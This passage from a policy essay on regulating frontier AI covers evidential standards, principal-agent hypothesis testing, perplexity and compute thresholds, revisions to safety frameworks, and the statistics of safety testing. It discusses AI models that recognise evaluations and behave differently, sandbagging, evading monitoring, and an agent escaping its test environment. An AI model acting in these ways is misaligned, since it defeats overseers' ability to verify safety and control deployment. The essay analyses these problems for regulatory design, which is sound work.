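| SB 53 (in force) | State must show that a developer broke the law | Statute and the developer's own plan | California courts | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | Developer must show that it has managed systemic risks | Legal duties, with risk criteria the developer sets | European Commission | Partly |
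| US framework and export controls (in use) | Developer must satisfy officials, in practice | Unknown | Executive branch | No |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Developer must obtain approval | Left largely to the regulator | New federal regulator | Not yet written |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Government must find a reason to block | No binding safety standard | New federal regulator | Not applicable |
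| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer must meet safety standards | Set by the government | Commerce Department | Not yet written |
| Anthropic's draft | Government must show a catastrophic risk | Harm threshold in the bill | Federal court | Yes, for the size of the harm |

No arrangement now in force both places the burden of proof on developers and uses a safety threshold written and published by a government. The SAFE AI Act could do both, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so until then officials would decide which models to stop without written standards.

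## Whether a fixed standard survives gaming and new knowledge

Once a regulator publishes an evidential standard, developers can calculate whether a weak system is worth submitting, tune a system to the published test, or carry on as before while the standard goes out of date. The decision to submit a weak system is the easiest to analyse because it is mostly about money, and the analysis gives a threshold that doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

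### A threshold based on the developer's stakes

Suppose a developer knows that its system is dangerous and the regulator does not. A safety test costs $10 million, approval would bring $1 billion in profit, and a dangerous system has a 10 percent chance of passing. Applying costs $10 million and returns $100 million on average, so the developer applies. If the law requires two independent passes, the chance of approval falls to 1 percent and the average return to $10 million. The developer pays for the first test and, one time in ten, for a second, so testing costs $11 million on average. It now expects to lose $1 million and has no reason to apply.

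In general, bluffing does not pay if

chance of false approval ≤ cost of applying ÷ profit from approval

The economist Aleksey Tetenov derived a limit of this kind for p-value thresholds in 2016, and *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) extended it to other kinds of evidence. In the paper's opening example, a drug trial costs $10 million, and 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of useless ones pass it. A company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. If companies then submit twenty useless drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of the approved drugs are useless.

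The limit works without a prior because it deters bluffers. A regulator that does not know how many applicants are bad has to prepare for the possibility that nearly all of them are, in which case nearly everything it approves will be bad if bluffing is profitable. Making bluffing unprofitable keeps the bad applicants from applying, so their number no longer matters. Bates and colleagues prove that a rule gives the best result in the worst case if and only if it makes bad products unprofitable. Officials A and B could therefore agree on two passes without discussing whether the probability of danger is 1 percent or 50 percent.

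Applying the formula to the FDA shows how much the profit matters. The table gives the average gain or loss for a company that knowingly submits a placebo, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| What the FDA requires | Chance of approving a placebo | Profit of $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
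| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The bottom row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency approved aducanumab after one positive trial and one negative one. If the confirmatory evidence in the FDA's 2026 draft added nothing, a placebo would need only one lucky trial and would have a 1 in 40 chance of getting it. A company expecting $10 billion from approval would then gain $200 million on average by testing a placebo. Few companies would knowingly do so, but many have drugs they privately consider unpromising, and a looser standard makes those worth testing too.

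### Profits tied to the evidence

Approval can be partial. Bates and colleagues also consider a regulator that caps what a company may earn according to the strength of its evidence. They measure strength with an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. If the cap equals the cost of the test multiplied by the e-value, the maker of a bad product can on average earn back no more than it spent on the test.

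The likelihood ratio in the opening example is a score of this kind. A pass scores 9.5 and a failure about 0.056. A dangerous system passes one time in ten, so its average score is exactly 1. If the test costs $10 million, the developer could earn up to $95 million after a pass and up to about $560,000 after a failure. On average, the developer of a dangerous system breaks even, while the developer of a safe one earns about $90 million. Scores from independent tests can be multiplied together, so developers can build up evidence in stages.

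A company that knows its product is good and can choose any contract of this type picks the familiar one, which grants full approval above a cutoff and nothing below it. A regulator might still prefer a graduated version for AI that lets a developer sell to more customers as its evidence improves. This would cap the developer's earnings but not the harm, since a model with a hundred customers could still attack a hospital's network.

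Two later papers relax the assumptions. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let the company choose the size of its trial. A company with a bad product picks the smallest trial the rules allow, because more data would make the product more likely to fail. An AI regulator should therefore set a minimum amount of testing as well as a pass mark. Hossain and colleagues also count it as a loss when good products never reach the market because their makers cannot afford to apply, which is a real concern with drugs for rare diseases. To balance that loss against false approvals, they have to assume that everyone knows how quality varies among products, which reintroduces a prior. Their analysis of three drug categories found that the conventional p-value threshold of 0.05 suited products with roughly median revenue.

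In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), Flora Shi, Martin Wainwright and Stephen Bates let applicants choose from a menu that pairs each test with a different reward. They design the menu so that each applicant does best by choosing the test that fits its private information, and the regulator learns something from the choice. For example, a developer confident in its system might accept a harder test in return for a wider release. The method requires the regulator to adjust rewards finely, and few regulators have that power.

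### Where the threshold falls short for AI

Testing an AI model costs little compared with what the model can earn. If an evaluation costs $1 million and approval is worth $10 billion, the chance of a false approval must be below one in 10,000 to deter developers from submitting unsafe models, which takes four passes instead of two. Training costs do not deter them, because they have already spent that money by the time they apply. If the government pays for testing, applying is free, so any chance of a false approval makes it worthwhile.

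Requiring extra passes does not screen out dangerous systems that recognise the test. Suppose 1 percent of dangerous systems do, and the developer of a dangerous system does not know whether its own is one of them. Applying for an approval worth $10 billion is then worth at least $100 million to that developer on average, before the cost of testing. To deter such applications, the regulator would have to charge a fee of about that size or hold a large deposit that the developer forfeits if the system proves dangerous. A deposit is fairer to developers of safe systems, because they get it back.

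An AI developer can also try repeatedly. A drug company cannot quietly rerun a trial on hundreds of patients, but a developer can run a published test privately, adjust the model and run it again. Suppose the first official attempt costs $10 million, each retry costs $1 million and a dangerous system passes 1 percent of the time. The first attempt breaks even only if passing would bring in a profit of $1 billion. But a developer that keeps retrying will spend about $100 million on average to earn that $1 billion. The limit therefore has to hold for the cheapest attempt, and the regulator needs to keep some of the test secret.

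A more basic difficulty is that Bates and colleagues assume the applicant knows how good its product is. AI developers often do not know, and many sincerely believe that their systems are safe. In the example with two $10 million tests, even a developer that thinks its system is probably dangerous should apply, because a safe system would pass about 90 percent of the time and earn $1 billion. Only developers at least 99.9 percent sure that their system is dangerous would stay away. Requiring three passes lowers that figure to about 98.8 percent. The threshold therefore deters developers who know their systems are dangerous, but hardly any who mistakenly believe theirs are safe. A and B disagree about how many dangerous systems this second group would submit.

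The formula also leaves out harm to other people. If a niche product would earn $20 million and the test costs $10 million, the test can deter a bluffer even with a 50 percent chance of false approval. That test would be too weak for a system that could injure bystanders, because a developer who wrongly believed a dangerous system was safe would get it approved half the time. A sensible regulator would calculate one limit on the chance of false approval from the developer's stakes and another from the losses to the public, and use the stricter one.

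### The dispute over perplexity

Even a well-chosen threshold works only if it applies to a good measure. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about which measure to use for limits on AI development. The proposed limits would apply before an approval decision and determine when a developer has to stop and produce more evidence of safety. A developer that could game the measure could avoid having to produce that evidence.

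Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If the probability is always one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict text but has not yet practised tasks for rewards (reinforcement learning).

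Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published his company's figures and asked for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

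On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits should loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

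Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

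The measure is also easy to manipulate. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan warned that developers could make the number worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text zero probability. An auditor would catch this at once, but subtler tricks exist. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more accurate model can have a worse perplexity if it is also more confident. A developer could therefore worsen a model's perplexity by making it overconfident, without changing its preferred answers.

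Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that. According to Larsen and colleagues, he had himself named advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies as challenges. The second looks easier to fix. As Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. An outside body could give every developer the same text and measure perplexity per character.

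Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a limit on loss would slow progress. It compares reasoning models with downloadable weights and finds that models with the same perplexity still improved over time, at about half the speed of the best open models (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once developers could improve their models only after pretraining. OpenAI's record also gives reason for doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

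Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies. If any one of these measures could trigger a limit, a developer would have to game all of them to avoid it, which is harder than gaming one. But the limit would also stop more harmless models, and measures such as the ability to evade monitoring require much more judgement than a loss figure.

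Larsen and colleagues still favour adopting a limit on perplexity, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates. They expect people to notice crude gaming and amend the standard. They are more worried about progress that developers make but do not use. A company could keep improving its methods during a pause, then advance very quickly once the limit loosened or someone stole its research. Their case for starting with an imperfect measure therefore depends on someone having the authority to amend it.

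### How a legal proxy comes apart from its purpose

Some laws already use a different measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count is a good proxy for dangerous abilities as long as those abilities require that much computing.

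A computing threshold can become a poor proxy for a model's abilities without anyone cheating. In 2024 researchers associated with Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model needed 10²⁶ operations when a legislature chose that number as its threshold, matching the model's performance 27 months later would take only a tenth as many. Developers could then reach the abilities that worried the legislators without crossing the threshold.

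California's fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations already seems to be missing some frontier models. Faisal reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer operations than that, including models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the figure as the computing used in a single training run. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may exceed the legal threshold in total. Any that do not would escape the state's disclosure duties for new frontier models, despite being among the most capable in the world.

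Deliberate avoidance can undermine a fixed standard faster. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 was just fast enough to fall under the rule. Within weeks the company offered the A800, a version for the Chinese market that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second and was legal to export. Customers could still train large models on it. The department took a year to rewrite the rule and drop the data-exchange criterion.

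A legislature can limit the damage by using a proxy to decide which systems to examine more closely, and something else to decide whether to approve them. The EU AI Act partly does this. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. It can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

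### How developers have rewritten their own thresholds

Developers provide the fullest record of how pre-set standards for frontier AI hold up. Most leading companies have published their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now rely on.

In a 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent. The grades depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the gap between 35 and 52 percent shows that even the highest-scoring framework fell short of commitments that competitors had already made.

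Some revisions have been sensible responses to new knowledge. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to correct them or shut them down. A fixed standard would have left these dangers out.

Other revisions are harder to judge. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that Claude Opus 4 had to meet, about a week before releasing the model with stronger safeguards. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that hold the model. Few companies could stop such a person, so the new standard may have been more realistic. But outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the threat or realised it could not meet the old standard in time.

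Competition has also weakened the commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to unilaterally stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

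That is a reasonable argument for a company, but it means a voluntary standard may be only as strict as the least careful competitor allows. Companies do sometimes pause or delay work anyway. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment, at what it called "a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. A regulator could remove much of the competitive pressure by applying one standard to every company, as OpenAI's leaders now want.

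SB 53 only partly addresses convenient revisions. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can therefore lower a threshold, release a model under the lower one and publish the justification afterwards.

### Fixing the procedure for changes

Developers, politicians and the regulator's own officials would put similar pressure on a regulator's standard. The regulator will have to revise the standard, but the legislature can set the procedure for revisions in advance.

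The officials who decide applications should not also control the standard, because they would be tempted to adjust it to the case in front of them. A legislature could set the acceptable risk, such as a 1 percent probability of danger, and let a separate technical body choose the tests and the number of passes required. The technical body could then respond to new knowledge about testing without reopening the political question of how much risk to accept.

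The law should also list the kinds of evidence that require this body to hold a review. These might include serious harm caused by an approved system, a finding that too many models deliberately trained to misbehave can pass the test, or a finding that models below a computing threshold are as capable as those above it. Such evidence would start a review without deciding its result. The list would make it harder for the body to ignore a test that no longer works, and for a developer to obtain a review just because its system was about to fail.

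Developers need notice of any change, and outsiders need a chance to object. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. The FDA's leaders skipped this kind of process when they announced the end of the two-trial default.

Most importantly, a new standard should never apply to a pending application. Relaxing the standard during a review helps an applicant that has failed or expects to fail, as happened when the FDA switched to a different test for aducanumab. Tightening it lets officials punish a company they dislike. If the standard for a current application cannot change, developers have less reason to lobby and officials have less reason to give in.

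One objection to a fixed standard is that officials may discover during a review that the test no longer works. If the share of dangerous systems that had learned to pass each test rose from 10 to 30 percent, a law requiring three passes would let through 2.7 percent of dangerous systems instead of 0.1 percent, and officials would still have to approve a pending system that passed. The best answer is probably a short-term emergency order, reviewed by a court, that would block the release without changing the standard.

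Slow revision is also harmful. If 20 dangerous systems come up for approval during the year it takes to replace a failing test, the office can expect to approve about 0.54 of them, compared with 0.02 when the test worked. At a loss ratio of 99, that increase is as bad as refusing about 51 safe systems. It is not unusual for a regulation to take a year to revise, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

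Delay does less harm when the proposed change would loosen the standard, because a safe system that has to wait can still go on sale later. The technical body could therefore tighten the standard for new applications within days, on provisional evidence, but loosen it only after the full period of notice and comment. These emergency measures would pile up without some limit, so each should expire after perhaps six months unless the body confirms it through the normal procedure.

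The protection for pending applications would also need an end date. A developer that expected a stricter standard could file early, with an unfinished model, to be judged under the old standard. The law could prevent this by treating any material change to the model as a new application and by ending the protection if the developer has not completed its tests within a few months.

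## Whether tests of AI systems can meet a fixed standard

A regulator can set a sensible limit on how often a system may fail, and keep it up to date, but still be unable to tell whether a system meets it. There may be too few tests to show that failures are as rare as the limit requires, or the tests may measure the wrong thing. More testing solves only the first problem. Driverless cars have mainly had the first problem, which years of driving have done much to solve, while general-purpose models have both.

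### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one trial tells us nothing about the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so

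p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 percent, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a record. The calculation uses no prior, so officials A and B can both accept it. (Saying that there is a 95 percent *probability* that the rate is below 1 percent would require a prior, although the uniform prior gives almost the same answer.)

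| Highest failure rate allowed | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A system's true failure rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is a third of the limit, the system completes the required trials without a failure 37 percent of the time, and if it is a tenth of the limit, 74 percent of the time. A regulator that wants to avoid false refusals should therefore let developers run more trials and still pass with a few failures.

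Running 300,000 trials costs little for a model that answers short questions. However, a popular model could meet a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 answers and still fail many times a day.

### Why aviation does not rely on testing

Testing software against aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one computer. The limit is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

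Littlewood and Strigini get much the same answer from Bayes' rule. An observer who starts out ignorant and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it survives another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, but only a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000. An observer must see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. A stronger prior would shorten the wait, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. For example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the program will probably run for a million must have more or less believed that from the start.

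In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure on a single computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers running at once. Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. Testers can't save time this way with flight control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second, or with a popular chatbot.

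Repairing faults as they appear does not help much, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, by the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that had been achieved, and by the 130th it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor restarts the count of failure-free operation after each repair. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks would likewise keep losing its record.

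Engineers have also tried having separate teams write programs that check one another, but experiments found that such programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. They therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. With independent failures, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. A regulator should be cautious when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another, especially if the developer trained both on much the same data.

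Aviation regulators therefore judge software on other grounds. The certification guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote describe good engineering practice and the documents a manufacturer must produce. They set no numerical limit on software errors, because the committee behind them found no method of estimating such errors that it could trust. *Design for Validation*, a paper on verifiable avionics, reports that after Britain certified the Airbus A320, an official at the aviation authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

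 The remedy proposed in *Design for Validation* is to design a system from the outset so that engineers can rigorously check it.

This weakens the precedent for the statistical certificate that Levy and Perl propose. The one-in-a-billion figure is a target for an aircraft function, and nobody shows by testing that the software meets it. Certified software has a good safety record, which suggests that careful engineering works. But aircraft engineers can keep designs simple, change them a little at a time and isolate the critical parts, all of which are hard to do with a large AI model.

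Under British nuclear regulators' guidelines, a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. About 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim at that limit. If the plant needed to be safer than the limit allowed, it had to have separate protection. An AI regulator could similarly cap how much safety a developer may claim from a model's good behaviour, and require restricted access or other safeguards to provide the rest.

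### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars more than twelve years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before release.

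Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers. Over that distance, the human rate would produce about 55 deaths on average and the lower rate about 44, a gap barely larger than chance variation. The paper rightly objects that such estimates rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, but a better formula cannot extract much information from so few deaths.

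Waymo's cars have now driven nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. Its comparison with human drivers, which Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered in September, implies roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
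|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal road safety agency, whoever was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the figure for all injuries because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The data are public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

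With three serious crashes observed, the expected number for such a fleet is at most about 7.8, with 95 percent confidence. That is 87 percent below the human figure of 58, if that figure is right. A regulator that required a serious crash rate of at most half the human rate could be confident that this fleet had met the standard on those streets.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check on Waymo's crash rate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Driverless operators had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read the incident reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. That rate was 68 percent below the rate for human drivers, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent. Deciding which crashes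 to keep was subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the two rates were about the same. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can have a lower crash rate and still drive worse than a careful person.

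Neither comparison covers motorways or much snow. Waymo also combines results from successive versions of its software, so millions of safe miles driven by older versions could hide a problem in the latest one. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so researchers cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

#### Deaths

Waymo considers its mileage too small to test whether its cars reduce deaths, and it reports deaths only in a combined category with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. But the human rate in their data predicts only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

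At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes on average over 271 million miles. (This is higher than the national figure implies, partly because the rate counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash.) Regulators could conclude with 95 percent confidence that a fleet with none or one was safer than human drivers, but not a fleet with two.

The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction cause many of both. It does not prove that deaths will fall, because a software fault that is harmless on most days could still kill someone in a rare situation.

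#### Evidence that comes after approval

Almost all of this evidence comes from cars that were already in service. Waymo makes a safety case before release to decide whether each new version is safe enough, then uses the crash record to check that process. A regulator could similarly approve a small fleet and let it grow as the record improves. Given the human rate of serious crashes, about 14 million miles without one would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers.

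Gradual approval works for self-driving cars because a bad driving system will usually have many minor crashes before it kills many people. It would not work for a model whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

### When the test differs from the use

The rule of three assumes the trials resemble real use. Waymo's miles come from real use, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do, or which tools they will connect to it. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

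Research on refusals cited by Levy and Perl found that wording alone can change the result. Suppose a model refuses all of 3,000 harmful requests. By the rule of three, it seems to comply with at most 1 in 1,000. But if testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one 100 times, and the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 1 in 10.

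Attackers choose their wording deliberately. If one wording in 1,000 gets past a system's safeguards, someone who tries 1,000 unrelated wordings has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works.

Tests for dangerous abilities are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test can carry out cyberattacks, but a model that fails may have been given the wrong prompt or poor tools. If testers succeed in bringing out an ability in 90 percent of the models that have it, a negative result is ten times as probable from a model without the ability as from a model with it. If they succeed only half the time, it is only twice as probable. A regulator will rarely know which success rate is closer to the truth.

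Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a negative test result shows safety only if the testers have thought of every important danger, chosen valid substitute tasks and brought out the model's full abilities. Clymer and colleagues' argument from incapability depends on much the same assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by criminals. Testers can work with experts who know how criminals operate, and can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, whereas criminals usually have only monitored access. They saw no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a method no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

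Predicting the abilities of future models requires more assumptions. Developers look for early warning signs, such as basic programming skill, which they expect to appear before the ability to hide malicious code. This works only if the early ability always appears long enough before the dangerous one for somebody to notice. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody could rigorously justify that assumption.

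Barnett and Thiergart proposed that developers publish and defend their assumptions, that outside experts review them, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions seems clearly worthwhile. The last requirement could have amounted to a ban, since Barnett and Thiergart believed that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions.

### Whether outsiders can repeat the tests

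Outsiders often cannot check a developer's tests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. A company may report that its model refuses 94 percent of harmful prompts but withhold the prompts and the scoring instructions. They cite a 2025 index that gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers.

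Even unusually open developers leave gaps in the evidence available to outsiders. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies tested the model. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety results.

Some test material is dangerous to publish, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. Researchers would publish their tests where that is safe, and otherwise show them to reviewers in confidence. Researchers who could do neither could still describe their results, but not use them to claim that a model was below a danger threshold. The proposal is for a machine-learning conference, but it may suit a regulator better, because a legislature can give a regulator the power to demand the material.

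Repeating a test can expose mistakes and selective reporting, but it cannot show that the test predicts what the model will do in use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, concluded that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Vishwarupe and colleagues).

### When a model recognises the test

One reason is that newer models more often recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave differently as a result.

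Suppose some of the dangerous systems in the opening example recognise every test and pass as often as safe systems do, while the rest still pass 10 percent of the time. The table shows how this changes the value of a pass and official B's estimate, which starts at 50 percent.

| Share of dangerous systems that recognise the test | Likelihood ratio of one pass | B's probability of danger after one pass | Lowest it can go after repeated passes |
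|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.5% | close to 0 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 16% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 36% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 48% | 47% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If r is the share of dangerous systems that recognise the test, the combined likelihood ratio of any number of passes cannot exceed 1 ÷ r. B can therefore reach the 1 percent limit only if fewer than about 1 in 99 dangerous systems recognise the test.

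None of the three main proposals for handling prior belief avoids this problem. If half of dangerous systems recognise the test, 43 percent of them will get approved under a fixed rule that requires three passes. If nearly all do, a pass is almost no evidence of safety, so officials who state their priors will barely revise them, and a court-like panel will learn almost nothing from a developer who brings only test passes.

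Failing the test is still evidence that a system is dangerous. If half of dangerous systems recognise the test, a dangerous system is 9.5 times as likely as a safe one to fail it. A regulator could therefore keep treating a failure as a reason to refuse a system after a pass had stopped being a good reason to approve one.

#### Measuring the test itself

A regulator would need to know what share of dangerous systems pass a test, which is hard to find out. If a test catches all 30 dangerous systems it is tried on, then by the rule of three we can be 95 percent confident that it would miss at most about 10 percent of such systems. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 dangerous systems, with no misses.

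Researchers can produce dangerous systems for testing by training models to misbehave. But 300 variations on one model, all trained in similar ways, provide much less evidence than 300 independent examples. They may also be easier to catch than a model that learned to misbehave without anyone intending it. The 10 percent pass rate in the opening example, which A and B never questioned, would therefore be one of the hardest figures to establish.

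### Which claims can meet a numerical standard

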